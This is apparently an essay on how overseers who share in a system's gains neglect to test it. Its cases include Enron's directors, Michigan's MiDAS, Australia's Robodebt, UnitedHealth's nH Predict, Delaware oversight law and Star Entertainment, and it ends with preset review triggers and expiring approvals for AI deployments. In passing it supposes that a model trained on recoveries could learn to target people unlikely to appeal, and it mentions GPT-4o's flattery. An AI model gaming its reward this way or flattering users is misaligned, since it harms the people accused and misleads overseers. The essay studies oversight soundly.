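Overseers can share in a system's gains without anyone bribing them to stay silent. Most shared stakes are legal, and many are public. Having a stake is also different from honestly believing that the system works. An honest believer would welcome a cheap, reliable test of the system, while an overseer with a stake may prefer not to know the result. Outsiders struggle to tell the two apart because people easily believe in whatever is making them money.

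Under the two-threshold rule, an overseer weighs the cost of a check against the loss it might avert. But an overseer with a stake in the system can gain from that loss. Suppose an agency collects $2,000 from each of 1,000 people its software accuses of fraud, and 900 of them are innocent. A review that cost $100,000 would also cost the agency the $1.8 million it took from innocent people. If the agency considers only its own budget, it should never order the review, however little it trusts the software.

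### Directors paid in shares

In 2000 Enron paid each director about $350,000 in cash, shares, share options and deferred payments tied to the share price. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted that the average at the 200 largest US companies was $138,747. Much of the Enron pay was in options, which let the holder buy shares later at a fixed price. Charles Elson, a governance scholar who testified to the Subcommittee, objected that with options "the worst you can lose is the expectancy of great riches". He and two other experts urged companies to pay directors in shares instead.

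The argument for directors owning shares is that they lose money when the company does, so they have a reason to look for trouble. The strength of that incentive depends on when they can sell. Suppose a director holds 10,000 shares priced at £100, and the company has a hidden fault. If the board finds it now, the price will fall to £85. If nobody looks, the fault will surface in three years and the price will fall to £60. A director who must hold the shares for five years is £250,000 better off if the board finds the fault now. A director who can sell next year at £100 is £150,000 worse off if the board finds it now, which is one argument for deferring directors' pay. An option to buy at £100 would be worthless at either lower price, so its holder gains nothing from early discovery.

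Research suggests that a financial stake can either improve oversight or bias it. Bhagat, Carey and Elson (1999), in *Director Ownership, Corporate Performance, and Management Turnover*, found that poorly performing companies were more likely to replace their chief executive when outside directors owned more shares. But those directors were already losing money, and a company whose shares are rising is a harder case. Magilke, Mayhew and Pike (2009), in *Are Independent Audit Committee Members Objective?*, had students play audit committee members in an experiment. Those whose pay depended on the current share price preferred aggressive accounting, those whose pay depended on the future price preferred overly cautious accounting, and those without share-based pay were the most objective.

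Real audit committees show a similar pattern. *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements* (Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson, 2008) found that companies which gave committee members more stock options were more likely to have to correct their accounts later. Such companies may also give more options to the executives who prepare the accounts, so the directors' options may not be the cause. On this evidence, owning shares probably helps directors act on bad news they already have, but it may make them less keen to look for it.

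Enron's directors might have behaved the same way if they had owned no shares, since their failure looks more like inattention than calculation. Members of the compensation committee said it had not occurred to them that huge option awards might tempt executives to manipulate earnings. Apparently no one on the committee had added up the cash bonuses for 2000, which came to almost $750 million in a year when Enron reported net income of $975 million.

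Consulting fees threaten a director's independence more directly than shares do, because managers can stop paying the fees if the director asks awkward questions, while the director would keep the shares. Enron paid one director, John Urquhart, $493,914 for consulting in 2000, on top of his pay as a director. Elson told the Subcommittee that such a director might fear losing the fees by objecting too strenuously.

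### Michigan's fraud software

Public agencies can profit from a faulty system even though they have no shareholders. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits. The state wanted it to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Government Technology reported that for the next 22 months MiDAS decided many cases, some dating back to 2007, with no human involvement.

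MiDAS checked benefit claims against the wages employers reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, so the system often spread a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight, averaging would make it look as if she had earned $500 in every week she claimed.

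Claimants in Cahoo v. SAS Analytics, a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court in 2019, said the system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as evidence of fraud. People found guilty had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, so a $5,000 claim could become a $25,000 debt. The state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

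The agency's revenue from the penalties rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year, according to Robert Charette in IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018). The state legislature later used money from the penalty fund to balance the budget, the website Boing Boing reported (2016). A critic quoted in The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016) called this "balancing the books on the backs of Michigan's poorest and jobless".

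The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong. That was true of the first cases the state reviewed. Of 22,427 cases, 20,965 turned out not to involve fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Charette gives later totals that cover more cases:

| How the case was decided | Cases | Share found wrong |
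|---|---|---|
| By the software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | About 70% |

The 70% matches the overall reversal rate that Deadline Detroit gives for August 2017. Staff involvement roughly halved the error rate, but almost half of the accusations were still wrong. The agency linked 72% of the reversals in staff-assisted cases to averaged wages in a progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

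### Who warned Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency could have learned from its own appeals that many of its fraud findings were wrong. In February 2016 the state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Appeals alone can overstate the error rate, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. To estimate the true rate, the agency could also have reviewed a random sample of unappealed cases. When the state finally reviewed unappealed cases, most of those accusations were wrong too.

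Steve Gray, a law professor who helped unemployed workers, also warned the state in public, telling Michigan Public (2015) that it had "cast too big a net" and was catching innocent people. The agency says it stopped making fully automated fraud decisions that month, August 2015, though a lawyer for claimants disputed this. It did not promptly reopen the old decisions. The following spring, the governor's office said state law prevented it from reviewing cases more than a year old. According to Michigan Public (2016), Sander Levin, a member of Congress, replied that the US Department of Labor disagreed.

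The state published its first review results in December 2016 and moved the agency's head to another job a few weeks later. By August 2017 it had repaid $20.8 million. A class action by people the state had falsely accused ended in a $20 million settlement in 2024, nearly nine years after the suit began.

None of this proves that officials ignored the errors to protect the income. The agency also had a large backlog, so a system that closed cases quickly would have been attractive even if it had earned nothing. But the agency had a share in the penalties and was slow to look for errors, while the people who exposed them, including the auditor, claimants' lawyers and Levin, had no share.

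### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made a similar averaging mistake on a much larger scale. Between 2015 and 2019, its government used a scheme called Robodebt to claim that people on welfare had underreported their earnings. The tax office had each person's annual earnings, but welfare payments depended on earnings in each fortnight. When people did not supply payslips, the scheme divided their annual earnings equally across 26 fortnights.

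Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. He then loses his job and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other 13 fortnights. In this simplified example, the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging spreads his A$26,000 over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, which cuts his calculated entitlement from A$500 to A$50. The scheme would claim he owed A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, when he owed nothing.

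Officials often asked employers for payslips before claiming a debt until Robodebt saved that work by leaving people to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes years later. The government promised in its 2015 budget to save A$1.7 billion over five years through a package of welfare measures that included the scheme. Because those savings were already in the budget, a minister who stopped the scheme would have had to find the money elsewhere.

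In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised officials that the law did not allow debts based on averaged income. The proposal that went to the Cabinet the next year still said that no change in the law was needed. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government could have tested the question in court by appealing, which would have risked a binding ruling against the whole scheme. It did not appeal, and it carried on averaging.

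The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, reviewed the scheme in 2017. The Ombudsman's report criticised how the department treated people and explained its decisions, but accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. The report did not settle whether the scheme was lawful, and ministers cited it to defend the scheme. The Ombudsman had no share in the savings, but relied heavily on the departments for information. A later public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman's office.

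The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible when the scheme began and later prime minister, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled, which he denied. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

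The Robodebt scheme saved far less than promised. According to the Royal Commission, it saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million. The government's financial interest in the scheme therefore rested on forecast savings, and an honest review of the accounts would have weakened the case for it even without counting the harm to people. Besides saving money, ministers wanted to look tough on welfare fraud.

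### What carries over to AI

MiDAS and Robodebt both applied fixed rules that people had written, so neither was AI in the modern sense. A lawyer could find the flaw in Robodebt by working through its rules by hand. A trained model usually has no such rules to read, so reviewers have to test its decisions against independent evidence. That takes longer and costs more, which gives an overseer who shares in the gains a defensible reason to put off the testing.

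The incentives carry over more directly. In both cases the government counted the money it recovered, while the people it accused suffered from its errors and had to prove their innocence. A modern system could make this worse without anyone intending it. If engineers train it to maximise the money an agency recovers, it may learn to accuse the people least likely to appeal, and its results will improve as it does. Governments that depend on AI-led growth have a similar but broader stake in AI's success.

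### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Private insurers can also save money by refusing to pay, and a current US lawsuit accuses UnitedHealth of using AI to do so. Its subsidiary naviHealth, which it bought in 2020 for $2.5 billion, makes nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with a database of six million others. The patients in the lawsuit belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each older person it covers, so the insurer saves money on every day of care it refuses.

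Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment and saved hundreds of millions of dollars. It also alleges that the company told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the tool's prediction and disciplined those who did not. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time but kept using it because only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

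Both numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The 90% is the plaintiffs' figure for how many denials are reversed on appeal, so it covers only patients who appealed. The 0.2% comes from a study of a different kind of insurance. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) gives industry-wide figures for Medicare Advantage in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of denials, and insurers overturned more than 80% of those. If every reversal was correct, at least about 10% of all denials were wrong. The true figure could be as high as 98%, because nobody re-examined the 88% that patients did not appeal. Michigan's error rate was just as uncertain until the state reviewed cases that nobody had appealed.

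Company documents provide better evidence. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019. In 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests, the insurer refused 12.6%. Its refusal rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% over the same period. Only the overall rate was public, so a regulator who relied on it would have missed the increase in nursing facility refusals.

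The report does not show that nH Predict caused the increase, and UnitedHealth told the Subcommittee that the tool did not decide admissions to nursing facilities. But the documents show that people who stood to gain from savings were judging the tools that produced them. In 2021 a company committee tentatively approved a different automated model after hearing that it had increased denials in tests. According to the minutes, denials rose because reviewers using the model found evidence against approval that they had missed before. That may be true, but the committee also needed to know how many of the extra denials were wrong, and patients would have borne the consequences of those errors.

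The plainest example in the report is another insurer, CVS, which considered requiring advance approval for fewer treatments but shelved the plan in 2022 because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". At UnitedHealth, shareholders alleged in August 2026 that the company had shut down an internal audit of its Medicare billing (Hughes, 2026, *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*). That allegation is about revenue rather than denials, and nothing so far links the audit to an AI tool.

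UnitedHealth denies the patients' claims. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson said that nH Predict is "used as a guide" to the care a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, denies that the company set the 1% target, that it disciplined staff for departing from it, and that the tool saved it hundreds of millions by wrongly refusing care.

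The judge has dismissed most of the original claims, several because federal law overrides them. The surviving claims concern whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, required the company to hand over documents on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, on staff incentives, and on how its internal AI Review Board had overseen nH Predict. UnitedHealth had argued that the review board's records were irrelevant. The court did not require the company to hand over the tool's source code or data.

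In August the two sides were also arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence that generally stops people from claiming damages over prices a regulator has approved. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families replied that they would have needed to find out what the company had told regulators and whether anyone had reviewed it. No court has yet decided whether their allegations are true. The families have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

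## What the law requires of directors while business is good

The families suing UnitedHealth are seeking money from the company. Shareholders can also sue directors personally for failing to oversee a company, which could give directors a reason to question a profitable system. But in Delaware, the US state where many large companies are incorporated, the threat of such a lawsuit is weak as long as the business appears lawful.

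### Protection for honest mistakes

Delaware judges start from the business judgment rule, which *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (Chandler, 2009) describes as a presumption that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A judge must side with directors who followed a rational process, even if the judge thinks their decision was stupid. Shareholders can overcome the presumption by showing gross negligence, which in this setting means something close to recklessness.

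Directors may not have to pay damages even for gross negligence, because Delaware lets a company's charter exempt them from damages for carelessness, as Citigroup's did. Shareholders of such a company can recover money from directors only for more serious faults, such as disloyalty or bad faith.

### The duty of oversight

The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, so it does not cover a board that never looks at a problem. In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. The state's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, went further in a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company whose employees had allegedly broken a federal law on payments for referrals. William Allen, who headed the court, wrote that directors could be liable for a "sustained or systematic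 failure" of oversight, though he thought this was possibly the hardest claim in company law to win.

In Stone v. Ritter (2006), the Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and set out two ways for directors to breach the duty:

- They make no attempt to set up a system of reporting or controls.
- They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it. Judges treat knowingly ignoring red flags as a failure of this kind.

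Either way, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Knowingly failing to do it counts as bad faith, so a charter clause does not protect them. Directors who did the job badly but believed they were doing it properly are not liable.

Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. The board normally decides whether the company should sue, so the shareholders must first show that most of the directors could not judge the claim impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. The shareholders must present specific facts to show this at the start of the case. Much of their evidence comes from board papers that they have a right to request.

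### Missing the danger in a boom

By late 2007 Citigroup had about $55 billion tied up in subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit. Shareholders said its directors had ignored warning signs since 2005, including a column by the economist Paul Krugman about a housing bubble, a large subprime lender's closure of all 229 of its retail offices, and other lenders' bankruptcies. In January 2008 the bank announced a further $18.1 billion write-down.

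Chandler, who by then held Allen's old post, dismissed the oversight claims. Citigroup had a committee responsible for risk, which met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007. The warnings were public signs of a worsening market and did not point to wrongdoing inside the bank. At most, they suggested that the directors had made bad business decisions. The shareholders also argued that most of the directors sat on that committee and counted as financial experts, but Chandler ruled that expertise did not hold them to a higher standard. Only a claim about the retirement package of the chief executive, Charles Prince, survived.

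Chandler gave two reasons for not holding directors liable for missing a business risk. The first was hindsight bias. People who know an outcome tend to exaggerate how predictable it was, so a judge looking back at a huge loss can hardly tell a careless board from an unlucky one. The second was that such liability would "cripple" directors' ability to earn returns by taking risks.

Both are sensible reasons not to punish directors for a bad bet. They are less convincing when the directors never asked how big the bet was, because a court can check whether they asked without deciding whether the bet was wise.

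### Ice cream and aircraft

Shareholders have done better in court when a board had no system for monitoring a central safety risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated a shareholder's claim against the board of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The board had no system for overseeing food safety, which the court regarded as "mission critical", according to *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*, an article by the law firm Sidley.

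Two years later the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the first and the second, as The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains. The judge, Morgan Zurn, let most of the case go ahead. A settlement then paid Boeing $237.5 million and required it to set up a safety committee of independent directors, appoint at least three directors with relevant expertise and separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive. The Blue Bell and Boeing rulings both came before any trial, so they established only that the allegations, if true, could amount to bad faith.

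In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off another Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, 2026). By then the board discussed safety at every meeting, and its new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders had filled 95 pages with warnings from the board's papers. Zurn thought these were at most "yellow flags", because they described general business risks, problems managers were already working on, or faults unrelated to the door plug.

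One of those warnings was about workers wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. In 2023 managers told the board that the problem had remained steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully improved it. Zurn decided this was a continuing risk that managers were addressing, not a red flag that required the board to act. A director trying to scrutinise Boeing might have concluded the opposite, since two years without improvement is a good reason to stop relying on managers' plans.

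In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden contrast the ruling with a 2025 case about Regions Bank. The bank's directors knew of an illegal practice but took a year and a half to end it while they planned how to replace the revenue. The court held that this delay could be evidence of bad faith. Making money from a practice is no defence once directors know it is illegal, and may count against them.

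### A system that is lawful, profitable and risky

Suppose an insurer's AI claims system saves £20 million a year and breaks no law that anyone knows of. Managers report on it every quarter, and no director asks for an independent test. A fault in the system then costs the company £400 million. Under Delaware law the directors would very probably not be liable, because they had a reporting system and nothing reported to them suggested illegality. Zurn quotes a 2022 ruling that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, although the judge could imagine an extreme exception.

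The directors would be more likely to be held liable if the system was central to the company's safety, as food safety was at Blue Bell, and they received no reports about it. The same would be true if they learned that the system was illegally refusing claims and let it continue while they looked for other savings, much as the Regions Bank directors allegedly did.

The distinction between business and legal risk is hard to apply to AI. Another ruling that Zurn quotes describes business risks as "shades of gray" and legal compliance risks as "black and white". Courts are still arguing over copyright in AI training data, so it is not black and white in the way that a rule requiring a factory to keep certain records may be. New statutory duties on AI developers would turn some business risks into legal ones.

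Directors may even be legally safer if they learn less. If an independent test revealed illegal behaviour and the board acted slowly, it would be in a worse legal position than if it had relied on managers' reassuring reports. A board that fixed the fault promptly would be safe. The temptation not to test is therefore greatest when a fix would be expensive, which is most likely when the company depends heavily on the system's profits.

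### Star Entertainment

Australian law sets a stricter standard. Under section 180 of its Corporations Act, directors and officers must act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position, and they can breach this duty without acting in bad faith. The companies regulator, ASIC, can sue them, and in December 2022 it sued 11 current and former directors and officers of Star Entertainment, one of Australia's largest casino operators.

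Suncity was the largest of Star's junkets, which are businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to a casino. Star's turnover from Suncity rose from A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9 billion in 2019, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). Star gave Suncity its own gaming room, Salon 95, and kept working with it despite reports of links to criminals. Star also let customers pay for gambling with China UnionPay bank cards, which the card company prohibited, and disguised the payments as hotel and other expenses. Between 2013 and 2019, customers used these cards to obtain more than A$900 million at the casino's bank terminals.

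Two executives admitted breaches before the trial. On March 5, 2026, Justice Michael Lee found that two more had breached their duties. The chief executive, Matthias Bekier, had not dealt properly with a report by the accounting firm KPMG on weaknesses in Star's controls against money laundering, and had not told the board about the card payments. He had also failed to manage the risks at Salon 95, even after newspapers reported on Suncity's dealings with a rival casino. Paula Martin, who was general counsel, company secretary and chief risk officer at the same time, had not properly informed the board about Suncity and had been involved in misleading Star's bank about the cards.

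Bekier tried to rely on Australia's version of the business judgment rule for some of the junket claims. Lee rejected this because Bekier, by his own evidence, had not considered the matter and so had made no decision for the rule to protect.

ASIC lost its case against the seven non-executive directors. Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*, a law firm's account of the judgment, explains that directors may rely on managers without checking until they know something that would make a prudent director suspicious. Lee found that what these directors knew did not require them to enquire further, and Bekier and Martin had kept some of the most serious problems from them. ASIC also weakened its case by overstating the threat to Star's casino licences at the time and by arguing that reasonable directors would have taken drastic steps, such as ending all dealings with junkets. Lee thought parts of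 its argument showed hindsight bias.

None of the seven directors testified, and Lee did not hold that against them. He relied mainly on documents, especially minutes. The directors argued that nobody could expect them to read in full the enormous board papers they received at short notice. Lee replied that directors control how much they are sent and when. He also warned against directors relying privately on AI summaries without an agreed policy.

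On June 17, 2026, Lee ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. Martin received a A$400,000 penalty and a seven-year ban, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). *Ex-Star CEO Fined $700K, Banned 6 Yrs On Director Breaches* (Wilson, 2026) reported that Bekier's penalty was about half what ASIC had wanted. The two executives who had settled paid A$180,000 and A$60,000 and accepted shorter bans. Bekier and Martin both filed appeals on July 14. ASIC did not appeal over the non-executive directors.

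Although the directors won, Lee made clear that he did not endorse how they had governed the company. *Star Entertainment Group* (2026), a summary by the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), quotes his concern about their "passive or insufficiently inquisitorial approach" to information about significant risks. He found only one notable occasion in the minutes when a director had pressed managers hard, over how they assessed a customer's credit. According to Practice Source's *Star’s former CEO and lawyer broke Corporations Act*, he also observed that journalists and a public inquiry, rather than Star's board or managers, had exposed the company's problems.

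The directors' passivity looks like a lapse of scrutiny by the definition used for Enron, though it did not breach their duty. Even under a standard of reasonable care, they had to investigate only after something made them suspicious. Good results make suspicion less likely, and managers who withhold bad news can prevent it altogether.

### Shareholder suits over AI

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Shareholders have filed AI-related suits elsewhere, but most are about what companies told investors.

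In December 2025, for example, a shareholder of DoubleVerify, which measures whether people see online advertisements, sued its directors and officers in a federal court in New York. According to The D&O Diary's *Digital Ad Analytic Firm Hit with AI Related Disclosure Suit* (2025), the complaint accuses them of breaching their duties, but most of its AI claims are about risks from other people's AI, such as competitors' tools and bots that imitate human viewers. The court appears not to have ruled yet. In August 2026 a judge let part of an investor suit against CVS proceed, as Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* reported. The investors say the company hid how much of its profit came from using AI. A suit like this may persuade a company to tell investors more about its AI systems without giving its directors a reason to test them.

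A suit against 13 of the directors and officers of Alphabet, Google's parent company, is closer to an oversight claim. A shareholder filed it in a federal court in California on November 11, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026). It alleges that Alphabet adopted an unlawful strategy of training AI on pirated works and people's voiceprints, and that the board ignored red flags. The allegations are unproven, but because they are about breaking the law, they fit the Delaware cases better than a complaint about risk alone would. California's suit against OpenAI over its safeguards is a different kind of case, because a state is suing a company.

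A board can see what lawyers might ask without facing such a suit. Reporters and a short-seller have questioned whether Megaspeed, a customer of the chip maker Nvidia, was helping China get restricted chips. Nvidia says a review found no evidence that it was. In *Nvidia board’s idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, an opinion article about the company's revered chief executive, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) ask who carried out the review and whether the reviewers reported to independent directors or to management. The answers would show whether the board had scrutinised the matter or only been reassured.

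### Would stricter liability make directors ask more?

Under the two-threshold rule, a board stops checking sooner when outsiders would bear most of the loss. This supports stricter liability, because directors who had to pay for some of that loss themselves would have a reason to keep checking for longer.

Boeing is a rough test of this, because the 2021 lawsuit forced its board to change. The directors heard far more about safety afterwards, though mostly from managers. Yet after the door plug blew off, federal inspectors listed 97 alleged breaches of manufacturing rules, and the certification errors had not become less common. Boeing had also lost many experienced workers because of the pandemic, and nobody knows how many accidents the reforms prevented. There is better evidence that the lawsuit improved the board's information than that it improved the factories.

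Critics reply that liability mostly produces paperwork. After the 2026 ruling, Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advised boards to keep records, made at the time, of how they engaged with risks. That is good advice, and minutes were important evidence at Star too. But suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would cost £400 million. An independent test costs £10 million and has a 90% chance of finding the fault, so it reduces the expected loss by £18 million. A consultant's review of managers' documents costs £1 million and has a 5% chance of finding it, so it reduces the expected loss by only £1 million. If a court would accept either as proof of good faith, directors who mainly want legal protection will choose the review.

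Liability could also make boards timid. Suppose the same system would earn £100 million if it had no fault, so that it is worth £75 million to the company on average. A director who owns 0.01% of the shares can expect to gain £7,500 from approving it. If a failure also brought a one-in-five chance of the director paying £1 million in damages, their expected cost would be £10,000, and they would do better to vote against a good project. Insurance that covered the damages would remove this problem but also much of the incentive to check the system.

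A general duty to manage risk well would be especially prone to these problems. Hurt's *The Duty to Manage Risk* (2014) argues that such a duty would be unmanageable, even though the lawful risk-taking behind the 2008 crisis did enormous harm. Delaware also has a practical reason for caution. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) points out that other states are trying to attract Delaware companies by arguing that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors.

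A narrower duty might avoid the worst of this. Before approving or renewing a high-risk system, directors would have to obtain evidence not selected by managers. A court could check whether they had done so without judging in hindsight whether the risk was worth taking. Directors could still commission a weak test, so the court would also have to consider whether the test could have found a serious fault.

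## Ways to keep a board asking questions

Courts judge directors after something has gone wrong, but a board can also bind itself in advance with rules that require a check even when no director sees a need for one.

Suppose a firm has 40 AI deployments, and its board requires an independent review of any that beats its yearly profit plan by more than a set margin. About four do each year, and each review costs $500,000, so the rule costs $2 million a year. A hidden fault would cost the firm $150 million, and a review catches 60% of such faults in time, so reviewing a faulty deployment saves $90 million on average. A review therefore pays for itself if the chance that the deployment has a hidden fault is above about 0.6% ($500,000 / $90 million).

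| Assumption | Chance of a fault at which a review pays |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.6% |
| Review catches only 20% of faults | 1.7% |
| Review also delays $1 million of gains | 1.7% |
| Firm bears only a quarter of the loss | 2.2% |
| Fault costs $15 million | 5.6% |

To estimate the chance that a reviewed deployment is faulty, suppose that 1 in 200 deployments has a hidden fault, and that a faulty deployment has a 40% chance of beating its plan by the set margin, compared with just under 10% for a sound one. About 2% of the deployments that trigger a review would then be faulty, and each review would avert an expected loss of $1.8 million. The review is therefore justified in the first three rows of the table but not in the last two, where the firm has less to lose.

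### Preset triggers

The firm's rule is a preset trigger, a threshold that starts a review without anyone having to voice suspicion. If Enron had automatically checked every partnership above a certain size, Charles LeMaistre could have learned what Andrew Fastow was earning from LJM without seeming to accuse him. A trigger also helps a board keep its commitment to check excellent results, since skipping any single check usually seems sensible at the time.

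Chicago's schools provided an unusually clear test of using good results to trigger a review. Teachers altered pupils' answer sheets in 3% to 5% of the elementary classrooms studied, according to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* In 2002 the school system let two economists retest classrooms under conditions that ruled out cheating. They retested 117 classrooms, 76 of them under suspicion, according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*. Of those 76, 51 had both large score gains and suspicious answer patterns.

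*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reported that scores in the suspected classrooms fell sharply on a retest. Classrooms with large gains but no other sign of cheating kept those gains, as did classrooms picked at random. If large gains alone had triggered accusations, good teachers would have been accused along with the cheats. For an AI deployment, the second clue, in addition to strong results, could be a profit that attribution cannot explain or a score that drops on tests the developers have never seen.

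Regulators have used a similar screen on hedge funds. The SEC (2011) announced its first cases from a programme that compared funds' returns with their stated strategies and other benchmarks. Hedge Fund Law Report's *Hedge Fund Managers with Unexplained Aberrational Performance* says that returns that looked too high, too low or inconsistent with the strategy led to further screening. Ogg (2012) reported in *SEC Charges Former $1 Billion Hedge Fund Advisory Firm* that the programme had produced seven cases by October 2012. These cases show that the screen could find fraud, but its accuracy also depends on how many honest funds it flagged.

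The SEC's head of enforcement first told Congress that the screen would flag any fund that steadily beat market indexes by 3%. Marcum's *What's an Honest Hedge Fund Manager to do* criticised the later, broader test as undefined. A vague threshold lets officials pick whom to investigate, but managers can deliberately stay below a published one. In the 40-deployment firm, a manager could avoid a review by asking for a more ambitious profit plan or moving some profit into the next year. The board would do better to measure gains against something managers do not set, such as the results of comparable deployments.

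Even if nobody games the trigger, it will miss many problems. In the example, 60% of faulty deployments never beat their plan by enough to set it off, and it would probably have missed GPT-4o's flattery too.

### Permission that runs out

A board can approve each AI deployment only until a set date and renew the approval only on fresh evidence. Normally a profitable system keeps running until somebody objects, and the objector has to explain why. With an expiry date, the managers who want to keep the system running have to justify it.

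Each of the 36 deployments that do not set off the trigger in a given year has about a 1 in 300 chance of being faulty. A full review of one would avert an expected loss of $300,000, which is less than the review costs. A lighter check that cost $100,000 and caught 40% of faults would avert an expected loss of $200,000. If approvals lasted three years, about 12 of these deployments would come up for renewal each year, or two at each of six board meetings, and checking them would cost $1.2 million a year. If approvals expired every year, six would come up at every meeting, and directors would probably start approving them without scrutiny.

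Direct evidence on expiry dates on approvals for company systems is scarce. The nearest is Rezende and Wu's finding that healthy banks did better when examiners visited more often, though a bank's permission to operate doesn't expire at each examination. NASA's flight reviews show how repeated reviews can go wrong, because each one started from what the last had accepted. A renewal should therefore compare the system with the standard in its original approval, using evidence gathered since then by someone other than the system's managers.

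Expiry dates alone also work poorly for AI. Major models have come out roughly every 110 days, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), so a system approved for three years could run on several different models before anyone reviewed it again. Approval should lapse early if engineers replace the model or the firm puts the system to a new use.

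A larger weakness is that the board may be unable to refuse renewal. If the firm has dismissed the people whose work the system took over, switching it off could be ruinous, and the managers asking for renewal will know that. The board can keep refusal possible by deciding at the start what would happen if approval lapsed. The firm might return to the last version that passed a check, or limit the system to fewer cases and keep enough trained staff to handle the rest.

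### Risk staff who can look for themselves

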